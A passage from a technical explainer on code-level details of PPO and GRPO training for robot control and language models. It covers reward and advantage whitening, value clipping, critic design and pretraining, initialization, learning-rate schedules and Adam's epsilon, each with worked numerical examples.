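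In a real minibatch, μ and σ come from many responses, but the effect is the same. At these values, ten more tokens add about 0.31 to a response's penalty, so its original score must be 0.25 points higher to compensate.

The term doesn't always count against length. Its sign depends on both μ and σ, as the same 30-token response shows with other final scores:

| Final score | μ | σ | Added to each token |
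|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.12 | 0.54 | +0.10 |
| 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 1.62 | +0.11 |

When the mean reward μ is positive, whitening penalizes length only if the standard deviation σ is below 1. When μ is negative and σ is below 1, it rewards length. The effect comes entirely from adding back μ after the division instead of μ/σ, which is the mean of the divided rewards. Adding back μ/σ would leave a plain division by σ, as in Baselines.

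Huang and colleagues compared PPO with and without reward whitening. Models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred them to human-written ones less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well. The judge generally favored longer summaries, so whitening seems to have lowered the win rate by making the summaries shorter, not by making them worse in other ways.

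A penalty of 0.03 per token would favor shorter summaries, which is consistent with the observed result. But this explanation rests only on arithmetic, and Huang and colleagues did not test it. The mean and standard deviation also change during a run, so the penalty may have been a bonus for part of the time. A third set of runs that divided by σ without adding a constant would settle the question.

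Whitening also leaves the critic's predictions in unknown units, because each batch has its own divisor and the critic learns a blend of them that can't be undone. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reuses the critic after training to guide a search over possible continuations of a text. The search has to add the critic's predictions to KL penalties in their original units. Liu and colleagues turned whitening off when they trained models for two of their tasks. For their chatbot they left it on and had to use an approximation that drops the penalty from the search. The fixed normalization of Ziegler and colleagues can be undone as long as the two constants are recorded.

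### Whitening advantages

Most RLHF programs based on PPO whiten advantages too, but without adding back the mean. This step is less risky because the KL penalty is already part of the reward when the program computes advantages, so dividing by the standard deviation scales the score and the penalty equally. With no separate entropy bonus to balance against, the division changes only the size of the policy's gradient, and Adam cancels much of that change.

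There is little direct evidence on whether whitening advantages helps. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the developers of the TRL library consider it important. Their own algorithm, KLQ, omits it because they saw no obvious way to include it when training the policy and the critic together on a single squared error. KLQ still reached about the same reward as TRL's PPO on summarization and dialogue with 1-billion-parameter models, and GPT-4o mini preferred its responses. That comparison used only 32 prompts per task, and the two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the result shows at most that a model can learn well without advantage whitening.

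### A 2023 ablation on a chatbot

Zheng, Dou and colleagues had earlier tried most of these operations on one model in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on Chinese data to be helpful and harmless. This group worked at Fudan University and ByteDance, and is not the Qwen team whose lead author is also named Zheng. They were mainly concerned with a failure in which the reward kept rising while people and GPT-4 saw no improvement. When this happened, the responses got longer and more uniform, and the model drifted far from its starting point.

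They ran PPO without extra measures and then added one operation at a time:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum | Same pattern as without it |
| Normalizing the score, then clipping it at ±δ | More stable, but the failure still seemed to develop with longer training |
| Normalizing and clipping advantages | Similar to clipping the score, but harder to tune |
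| KL penalty on each token, with a weight of 0.05 | Stable over long training |

The first row contradicts Engstrom and colleagues' result on robots, as Zheng and colleagues point out. The difference makes sense if reward scaling is meant to protect the critic from large returns, because a reward model's scores are already small. Dividing the scores by a constant also doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which was the problem in these runs.

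Clipping the score limits what the policy can gain from such mistakes. Zheng and colleagues tried several limits, including δ = 0.3. If the normalized scores follow a bell curve, about 76 percent of them lie beyond ±0.3 and would be clipped to one of those two values. Like the sign rule for Atari, this would discard most of the information about how good or bad each response is. Looser limits led to higher rewards late in training, but Zheng and colleagues warn that the higher rewards did not mean better responses.

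Their final recipe, PPO-max, normalizes the score by its running mean and standard deviation, clips it, and then adds the KL penalty. This order changes the effective β. They found the KL penalty critical for stability, so some of the benefit of normalizing the score may have come from a stronger penalty, depending on the spread of their reward model's scores.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It compares training curves from short runs on part of the data, and its goal was stability rather than the best final model. However, it showed early on that findings about reward scaling in robot control don't necessarily carry over to chatbots.

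### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO has no critic to protect, yet it kept the division, with a separate divisor for each question's group of responses. With eight responses and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the advantages are:

| Correct answers | Correct, with division | Wrong, with division | Correct, without | Wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
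| 4 of 8 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues objected to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. When a question is very easy or very hard for the model, its rewards are nearly all the same and the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives the question extra weight. PPO's usual normalization divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which doesn't change the questions' relative weights. Their version, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also removes GRPO's averaging over each response's length.

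Models trained with Dr. GRPO performed about as well as those trained with GRPO and wrote shorter wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the averaging over answer length, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the division. The shorter answers more likely come from removing the length averaging, because GRPO penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer.

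The extra weight is also smaller than you might infer from the figure of 2.65. The absolute values of the eight advantages sum to 5.3 for a question with one correct answer and 8 for a question with four. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the sums are 1.75 and 4. The evenly split question has the larger total either way, but the division reduces the ratio between the two from 2.3 to 1.5.

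Whether a flatter weighting counts as a bias depends on what training is supposed to maximize. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Without the division, the average update follows the gradient of p. With it, and with a large group, the average update follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

*What Is the Objective of Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) points out that GRPO and Dr. GRPO maximize different functions of the success rate p. Dr. GRPO maximizes p itself, averaged over problems. GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so it maximizes 2 arcsin √p, which also rises with p but is steeper near 0 and 1. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 increases this function by 0.083, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 increases it by only 0.020. Dr. GRPO's objective is therefore better in principle for average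 accuracy, but researchers who want the model to make progress on problems it almost never solves have a reason to keep the division.

This defense applies only to rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives seven responses 0.50 and the eighth 0.51. The division turns that difference of 0.01, which may be noise, into an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the eighth response had been the only correct one. DreamerV3's percentile scaling guards against this by dividing only when the divisor is greater than 1, so it never inflates advantages. Sullivan and colleagues kept this safeguard.

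Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the relative weight of the KL penalty, in the opposite direction from score normalization in PPO. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss after dividing the rewards, so a small standard deviation increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. With β = 0.04, a question with one correct answer in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, which gives an effective β of 0.04 × 0.33 = 0.013. For an evenly split question, the effective β is 0.02. Programs that turn off the penalty avoid this problem.

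*Tricks or Traps?* (2025) recommends a compromise, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In a batch with one question of each of the first two kinds in the table, the divisor is 0.42 for both. The correct answer to the hard question then gets an advantage of 2.06, and correct answers to the evenly split question get 1.18. The ratio between these advantages is the same as without division, and the advantages across the batch still have a standard deviation of 1.

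The choice may matter little in large-scale training. Khatri and colleagues tried all three versions for their recipe, found that they performed about equally well, and chose the batch version.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can matter more in combination with other settings. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, worked without ratio clipping, while GRPO needed clipping. They attribute the difference to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. For rewards of 0 and 1, the group's standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles every advantage. A lower learning rate might therefore also have stabilized GRPO.

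## Value clipping and the design of the critic

GRPO does without a critic, but PPO depends on one, and OpenAI's Baselines library trains it differently from the way the 2017 paper describes. The paper uses a plain squared error. The code also limits how far each prediction can usefully move in one iteration, much as PPO limits the probability ratio. Let V be the critic's new prediction for a state, V_old its prediction before the current round of updates, and y the target. Engstrom and colleagues give the loss in the code as

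L = max( (V − y)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − y)² )

The code uses the same ε for the critic as for the ratio, which is 0.2 on the robot tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose the old prediction is 10 and the target is 20:

| New prediction | Plain error | Clipped prediction | Clipped error | Loss (the larger) | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 110.25 | 9.8 | 104.04 | 110.25 | pushes it up |
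| 10.1 | 98.01 | 10.1 | 98.01 | 98.01 | pushes it up |
| 10.5 | 90.25 | 10.2 | 96.04 | 96.04 | no gradient |

When V is 10.5, the clipped prediction stays at 10.2, so a small change in V does not change the loss, and the gradient is zero although the critic is still 9.5 short of the target. Gradients from other states can move the prediction further, but this state contributes no gradient until the next batch, when V_old is updated. At roughly 0.2 per iteration, the critic needs about 50 iterations to get from 10 to 20. On the robot tasks, that is about 100,000 steps, a tenth of a typical run.

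Real returns can be much larger. A robot that earns 2.5 points per step has a discounted return of up to 250 at γ = 0.99. A critic that starts near 0 would need 1,250 iterations to reach that value, but a run of a million steps has only about 490.

If the program divides all rewards by 50, the old prediction in the example becomes 0.2 and the target becomes 0.4. The gap equals ε, so the critic can close it in one iteration. Baselines scales rewards on the robot tasks so that returns have a standard deviation of roughly 1. An error of one standard deviation then takes about five iterations to correct, so the clip does little harm. Without the scaling, the same clip could severely slow the critic's learning.

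This dependence also complicates Engstrom and colleagues' finding that reward scaling matters. Half of their agents without reward scaling used value clipping, so part of the benefit of scaling may have come from making the clip less restrictive. Their histograms do not show results for each combination of the two settings.

### Evidence from control and use in RLHF

Engstrom and colleagues ablated four optimizations and listed all but value clipping as important. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried, and recommended against it. Their base configuration normalized the critic's targets, so the clip probably acted on numbers of roughly unit scale, where it should do the least damage. The catalog of 37 details on the ICLR Blog Track keeps the clip only to match Baselines.

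Value clipping reached language models through Ziegler and colleagues' use of the Baselines program. In the N+ recipe for summarization, Huang and colleagues list a separate ε for the critic, also set to 0.2. Their reward models' scores have standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9, so at 0.2 per batch, correcting an error of one standard deviation takes about seven to ten batches. A run has about 1,950 batches, which suggests that the clip has only a small effect.

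The case for value clipping in RLHF rests mostly on precedent. Ahmadian and colleagues turned off both clips together in their experiments on language models, and this did not hurt learning. Their result gives no reason to keep value clipping, though it does not isolate its effect. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), two later studies of critics for language models, use a plain squared error, but neither compares it with the clipped loss.

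### How well critics predict returns

Even without value clipping, a critic may learn to predict something other than the true returns. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested critics from PPO and TRPO runs on held-out data in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. On Walker2d, the critics' predictions were close to the training targets but about 50 percent off the true returns.

A critic can be close to its training target but far from the true value, because the target is partly made of the critic's own predictions. PPO's target is the critic's earlier prediction, V_old, plus the GAE advantage. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and never falls, so every state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, but the critic predicts 150 everywhere. Each one-step error is 1 + 148.5 − 150 = −0.5. With λ = 0.95, these errors add up to an advantage of −8.4, which makes the target 141.6. The critic's prediction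 is 50 percent above the true value but only 6 percent above its target.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much noise the critic removes from the gradient. They computed the policy gradient repeatedly from separate batches and checked how closely the directions agreed. They did this on Walker2d and Hopper with three baselines: zero, the critic from training, and a near-perfect critic fitted to five million steps from the current policy. The near-perfect critic reduced the noise far more than the critic from training. With batches of about 2,000 steps, a normal size for PPO, the critic from training looked only slightly better than no baseline.

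Agents trained without a baseline earned just over a tenth of the reward of agents trained with one. A baseline that only slightly improves the direction of each update can still make a large difference over hundreds of updates. Ilyas and colleagues also ask whether the critic does more than reduce noise, but their test cannot settle this because removing the critic also removes the predictions that GAE uses in place of later rewards.

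Better critics seem to help in robot control. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) randomly perturbed copies of the critic and searched among them for a better fit. The search needed no extra experience, and the policies learned from fewer samples and reached higher returns on common benchmarks.

### Shared and separate networks

A critic can be a separate network or an extra output on the policy's network. Baselines uses one shared network by default and on Atari, but its settings for MuJoCo robots use two separate networks. Sharing saves computation on Atari because the program processes each image only once. The layers that locate the ball in Breakout are also useful for choosing a move and predicting the score.

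The drawback of sharing weights between the policy and the critic is that their objectives conflict. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that separate networks did better on four of five robots. They recommended a wide critic that shares no layers with the policy.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) tries to get the benefits of sharing without the interference. Its algorithm, PPG, alternates between two phases:

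1. In the policy phase, PPG trains separate policy and critic networks with PPO's objectives for several iterations, and stores the states and the critic's targets.
2. In the auxiliary phase, it trains the critic further on the stored data. It also trains an extra output on the policy network to predict the same targets, while keeping the policy's action probabilities close to what they were.

The policy network thus learns features useful for predicting returns, without interference from the critic's gradient while it learns to act. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), PPG generalizes to unfamiliar observations significantly better than PPO.

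PPG's two networks have about twice as many parameters as PPO's shared one. A smaller version uses a single network and blocks the critic's gradient from the shared layers during the policy phase, but lets it reach all the layers during the auxiliary phase. This version performs almost as well, so the timing of the critic's gradient seems to matter more than whether the networks are separate.

A separate critic takes little memory when training a robot controller but a lot when training a language model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer need 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter.

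### Starting the critic from the reward model

A critic for robot control starts with random weights, but in RLHF the critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which already outputs one number for a piece of text. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020, and the N+ recipe follows them. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this initialization gives the policy better gradients at first and reduces unwanted drift.

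The reward model's output, however, is meaningful only at the end-of-text token, while the critic has to predict the final score from every token. In one summary that Huang and colleagues show, the reward model outputs −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. If 0.65 is a typical score for that prompt, a critic copied from this model starts about 5.5 too low at the first token. With value clipping at 0.2, correcting this error takes about 28 batches, or less than 2 percent of the run.

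Summaries in the N+ experiments are at most 53 tokens long, but Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition mathematics with a long chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When they used a critic copied from a reward model, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues trace this to the critic's low outputs at early tokens. Suppose the critic's predictions rise by 0.01 with every token because the text looks more complete. With γ = 1, each one-step error before the end is then +0.01. At λ = 0.95, these errors give an early token in a long response an advantage of 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2. A token with only ten such errors ahead gets 0.08. Early tokens therefore get higher advantages than late ones regardless of their content, and Yuan and colleagues argue that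 this pushes the model toward short responses.

Their remedy is to train the critic before the policy, by freezing the policy, having it generate responses, and training the critic to predict the actual final rewards. After the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. They suspect that the critic overfits after 100 steps of pretraining. With only a few dozen exam problems and no repeated training runs reported, the drop at 150 could also be noise.

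### Separate values of λ for the policy and the critic

A pretrained critic still has to adapt as the policy changes, and PPO's usual λ of 0.95 makes this difficult in long responses, because the final reward contributes almost nothing to the targets for early tokens. With λ = 1, the target is the final reward.

That target is noisier, but Yuan and colleagues argue that noise harms a critic less than a policy, since the critic is only fitting an average. They therefore set λ to 1 for the critic and keep a lower value for the policy. They call PPO with this change and critic pretraining VC-PPO. The table gives its accuracy with responses limited to a context of about 8,000 tokens:

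| λ for the policy (λ = 1 for the critic) | AIME accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

With the same 8,000-token limit, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 percent and GRPO scored 35.8 percent. The jump from 5.6 to 49.0 in the paper's introduction compares PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000. VC-PPO's 36-point gain over PPO at 8,000 tokens is much too large to be chance. Its 6-point lead over GRPO is less certain, although it grew to about 10 points with the 16,000-token limit.

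The paper also reports 29.4 percent for VC-PPO "without Decoupled-GAE", its name for using separate values of λ for the policy and the critic. This score and two of the three others match the last row of the table, so that version probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the comparison shows that the policy benefits from a lower λ, but it does not test whether the critic needs λ = 1.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also from ByteDance, provides better evidence on the critic. It makes seven changes to PPO and removes them one at a time. The scores are the average percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem.

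| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
| VAPO without a λ that depends on length | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper limit on the ratio | 46 |
| VAPO without equal weight for all tokens | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

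Removing either of the two changes to how the critic learns causes the largest losses, at 49 and 27 points. The losses from removing each change individually add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend heavily on one another. Without pretraining, for example, responses collapse as they do with ordinary PPO, and the other six changes have little effect.

The length-dependent λ is for the policy only. For a response of l tokens,

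λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

This gives a λ of 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. GAE's horizon is about 1/(1 − λ) tokens, so each token's advantage depends mainly on the next 5 percent of the response's length. The final reward still has almost no direct weight at the first token, about e⁻²⁰. An early token can receive credit only if the critic's value estimate rises when the solution improves, which explains why VAPO needs such careful critic training.

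VAPO scored 60 to 61 in each of three runs. DAPO, a critic-free method derived from GRPO, had scored 50 with the same starting model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic. VAPO uses DAPO's higher ratio limit and equal token weights, but it also trains the model to imitate correct answers, which accounts for about 6 points in the table.

### Whether critics can compare reasoning steps

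VAPO's design assumes that a critic can distinguish good reasoning steps from bad ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this assumption on ordinary PPO, in work first released in 2024. Their largest model was DeepSeekMath 7B, which they trained on competition mathematics problems. To estimate the true value of a partly written solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and calculated the fraction of correct answers. They called a critic's prediction accurate if it was within 0.05 of that fraction.

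The critic's accuracy rose slowly during training to 65 percent. Kazemnejad and colleagues also had it pick the best of five possible next steps, and for most of training it did little better than chance. Its errors grew toward the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that it memorizes typical openings and fails on the more varied text that follows.

This critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks tested. Such values usually suggest a well-trained critic, but a critic can reach them while giving every step of a solution the same value. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. A critic that recognizes only which half a problem belongs to has an explained variance of 0.81.

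VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. At each reasoning step, the model writes nine continuations, and the fraction that reach the correct answer becomes the value of that state. Sampling this way requires restarting from intermediate states, which a language model can do from any point in a text, whereas most robot environments restart only from the beginning. The original TRPO paper had a similar variant called "vine". The sampled values were accurate 70 to 90 percent of the time. Nine samples can't produce a value within 0.05 of one half, since the nearest fractions are 4/9 and 5/9, so most states must have been close to certain success or failure.

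Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one, but VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 and 3 times faster, respectively. The extra computation grows quickly with the length of the reasoning. For a ten-step solution, generating nine continuations from each step, with an average length of about half a solution, is equivalent to generating 45 extra solutions. For a 100-step solution, it is equivalent to generating 450. The method therefore suits the short solutions of 2024 better than the long reasoning that followed, but the measurements show what an ordinary critic fails to learn.

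### Dropping the critic or repairing it

GRPO's group average can replace the critic as a baseline. But when λ is below 1, PPO also uses the critic's predictions in place of later rewards. This is called bootstrapping, and it can give tokens in the same response different credit. Much of the argument for keeping a critic therefore depends on whether bootstrapping helps.

Researchers who favor using a critic cite VC-PPO and VAPO. However, *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that PPO and even the plain policy gradient also do unexpectedly well on language models, and concludes that the gains from reinforcement learning do not come only from GRPO's baseline. If so, the choice of baseline may matter less than supporters and opponents of critics assume.

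Wei and colleagues argue that the answer depends on batch size, and that earlier comparisons missed this because each typically used only one. A larger batch averages out noise, but it can't correct the bias from an inaccurate critic. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true gradient, and equals 1 if they point the same way. The noise scale ν is its variance relative to the squared length of its average gradient. With B responses per update, the expected cosine is approximately

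c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. The formula then gives:

| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

PPO's critic helps with small batches and hurts with large ones. Wei and colleagues measured gradient alignment and noise on HalfCheetah, giving the whole reward at the end of the episode, as in language-model training. PPO's gradient always had the lower alignment, but it was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003.

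They then compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 4,096 tokens, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO at batch sizes of 4 and 16. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. The other task was command-line work, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model did better with PPO at batch sizes of 128 and 512, by up to 5.9 points, and the methods tied at 2,048.

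The versions of PPO all used VAPO's formula for λ, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, where a lower α means heavier bootstrapping. At the first token of a long response, these settings give the actual outcome a weight of about 0.005, 14 and 51 percent respectively. On mathematics, GRPO overtook the version with α = 0.1 once the batch size reached 1,024, but only tied with the other two. VAPO itself bootstrapped even more heavily, with an α of 0.05, and used 512 responses per update. Its lead over DAPO might therefore disappear at larger batch sizes, but nobody has tested this with VAPO's model and data.

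On the control tasks, Wei and colleagues also removed bootstrapping by setting λ to 1. Scores stayed within 0.004 of those with α = 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a critic used only as a baseline did about as well as one with light bootstrapping. This weakens the claim that critics help mainly by giving each action its own credit, at least for simulated robots.

Wei and colleagues also pretrained the critics in the language-model runs and gave them information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer or the tests that grade a job. The critic in the 2019 code had neither advantage. The extra information doesn't bias the gradient, because it doesn't depend on which token the policy picks next. The results therefore support using an improved critic rather than the original design.

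Compute use follows the same pattern. On the command-line task, PPO with 128 responses per update and α = 0.5 matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less compute. These runs used one training seed per setting, so the exact batch size at which GRPO catches up is uncertain. In the mathematics runs, which used three seeds, PPO also did better at small budgets and GRPO at large ones.

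## Initialization, learning-rate annealing, Adam's epsilon and gradient clipping

PPO uses the rewards and the critic to compute a gradient, then uses the gradient to update the network's weights. Four code-level choices affect this update: the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule, a small constant called epsilon in the Adam optimizer, and a cap on the gradient's size. Their measured effects on simulated robots range from a 66 percent gain to no difference.

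### Starting weights

Baselines initializes each layer's weights with an orthogonal matrix, which rotates a vector without changing its length. This keeps signals from shrinking toward zero or growing too large as they pass through the network. Baselines then multiplies each matrix by a scale, which the catalog of 37 details on the ICLR Blog Track gives as √2 for hidden layers, 1 for the critic's output layer and 0.01 for the policy's output layer.

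The 0.01 scale seems to matter most. Suppose the last hidden layer of a robot's policy has 64 units with typical values of ±0.6. At a scale of 1, the mean torque for a joint would typically be about 0.6 in either direction, more than halfway to the limit of 1, and the direction would depend on the random weights and the robot's observations. At a scale of 0.01, the mean would be about 0.006, so the robot would push each joint both ways about equally often in every state, and the first batches would show which way works better.

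In a game with four actions, the same scale makes the initial policy nearly uniform. Network outputs of 1, 0, 0 and −1 give the actions probabilities of 53, 20, 20 and 7 percent. If the outputs are 100 times smaller, every probability is within 0.3 points of 25 percent.

The 66 percent gain, on Humanoid, came from shrinking only the initial weights of the policy's last layer, which Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend making 100 times smaller. In their tests, the scale of the critic's last layer had much less effect, and only two of the schemes for initializing the other layers did worse than the rest. They suspect that a good initial action distribution already ensures enough exploration, which would explain why an entropy bonus helped on only one robot.

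Engstrom and colleagues also found that initialization mattered, but they switched the orthogonal matrices and the layer scales on and off together. In the larger study, the initialization scheme for the other layers made little difference, so the benefit probably came from the small initial scale of the policy output layer rather than from orthogonality.

### New output layers on a pretrained model

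A pretrained language model already has good starting weights, and its first outputs should be far from uniform. But RLHF adds two output layers that pretraining does not supply, one in the reward model and one in the critic. Each turns the network's activations into a single number.

Huang, Liu and von Werra found that OpenAI's 2019 program initializes these two layers differently. The reward layer gets random weights with a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of activations it receives. For the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, d is 1,280 and the standard deviation is 0.028. If the activations have a size of about 1, the first scores have a spread of about 1. OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper mistakenly omits the square root, and following its formula would make this model's initial reward weights 36 times smaller.

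The critic's output layer starts with all its weights at zero, so the critic predicts 0 for every token. This is a sensible first guess because the program has already normalized the scores to average 0 on the starting model's responses. The policy and critic share a network in this program, and the zero weights also prevent the critic's gradient from reaching the shared layers on the first step. Later recipes start the critic from the reward model instead. Huang, Liu and von Werra copied both choices for fidelity and did not test alternatives.

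### Learning-rate annealing

Baselines anneals the learning rate linearly to zero, starting from 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the robot tasks and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ on Atari. Large early steps let the policy learn quickly, and small late steps keep the noise in each batch from changing it much.

Engstrom and colleagues needed learning-rate annealing to reach PPO's highest rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw a sizable gain only on Ant (15 percent) and called annealing "of secondary importance". Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring, because their averages include the early part of each run, when annealing has barely lowered the learning rate.

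Suppose a robot's score rises steadily from 0 to 3000 without annealing. Suppose also that annealing adds nothing in the first half of training, and that its benefit then grows steadily to 20 percent at the end. Annealing would raise the final score from 3000 to 3600, but the average over training only from 1500 to 1625, or about 8 percent.

The surrounding settings also differed. Half of the agents in Engstrom and colleagues' ablation lacked reward scaling and half lacked the special initialization, and a falling learning rate may have partly made up for this. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the optimizer around a configuration that already worked well. The two findings also conflict less than they seem to, because Engstrom and colleagues called the effect significant without giving its size. The lower average learning rate is unlikely to explain either result, since both groups also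 varied the initial rate. It is unclear why Ant benefited most. Ant and Humanoid both trained for two million steps, twice as long as three of the other robots, so training length alone doesn't explain this.

Language-model work adopted learning-rate annealing with little testing, for the reward model as well as the policy. The 2019 program also lowers the reward model's learning rate to zero, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used a cosine schedule for it in the N+ recipe. With verl's default constant rate, the programmer does not need to know the length of the run in advance and can extend it later.

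Researchers have tested how the learning rate should change with the batch size. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) starts from a rate of 10⁻⁶ for batches of 1,024 responses and compares three rules for batches of 8,192:

| Rule | Learning rate at 8,192 responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it constant | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Slower learning |
| Scale with the square root of the batch size | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Best trade-off |
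| Scale with the batch size | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Unstable |

Scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size makes sense for an optimizer like Adam, whose steps are about the same size whatever the batch size. If the gradients are mostly noise, the weights take a random walk whose spread grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. With batches eight times larger, training takes an eighth as many steps for the same number of responses, so the learning rate can rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, without increasing the spread.

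### Adam's epsilon

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient. At each step it changes the weight by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at some value g, then m equals g and √v equals |g|, so the weight moves by |g| / (|g| + ε) times the learning rate. This means ε barely affects weights whose gradients are much larger than ε but nearly freezes those whose gradients are much smaller. The table shows the step as a percentage of the learning rate.

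| Steady gradient | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9 | 99 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 50 | 100 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 91 |

Baselines hard-codes Adam's ε as 10⁻⁵, while PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸. The choice doesn't seem to matter on the robots. Andrychowicz and colleagues found no difference between the values they tried, and Engstrom and colleagues used PyTorch's default, according to the catalog of 37 details.

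Gradients can be far smaller in a language model. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on MiniMax's reasoning model, reports gradients from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, most of them below 10⁻¹⁴. It warns that verl's default ε of 10⁻⁸ can keep training from converging. With that ε, as the table shows, a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ would move at a millionth of the intended rate. MiniMax used an ε of 10⁻¹⁵.

The company also lowered β₂, which controls how quickly v discounts past gradients, from 0.999 to 0.95. This shortens v's averaging window from about 1,000 steps to about 20. The company says it did this because gradients from one step to the next were only weakly correlated. The report does not vary these settings one at a time, so it does not show how much each contributed.

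### Where TensorFlow adds epsilon

Both of Adam's running averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Adam corrects for this at step t by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where β₁ controls the memory of m. PyTorch adds ε to √v after the correction and TensorFlow adds it before. TensorFlow's version therefore behaves like PyTorch's with a larger epsilon:

effective ε = ε / √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

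With β₂ = 0.999, the divisor at the first step is 0.032, so an ε of 10⁻⁵ acts like 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁵, the steps as a percentage of the learning rate are:

| Step | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 50 |
| 100 | 24 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 50 |

For weights with small gradients, TensorFlow's placement of Adam's epsilon acts as a warm-up, gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training. Moving the code to PyTorch with the same settings removes this warm-up.

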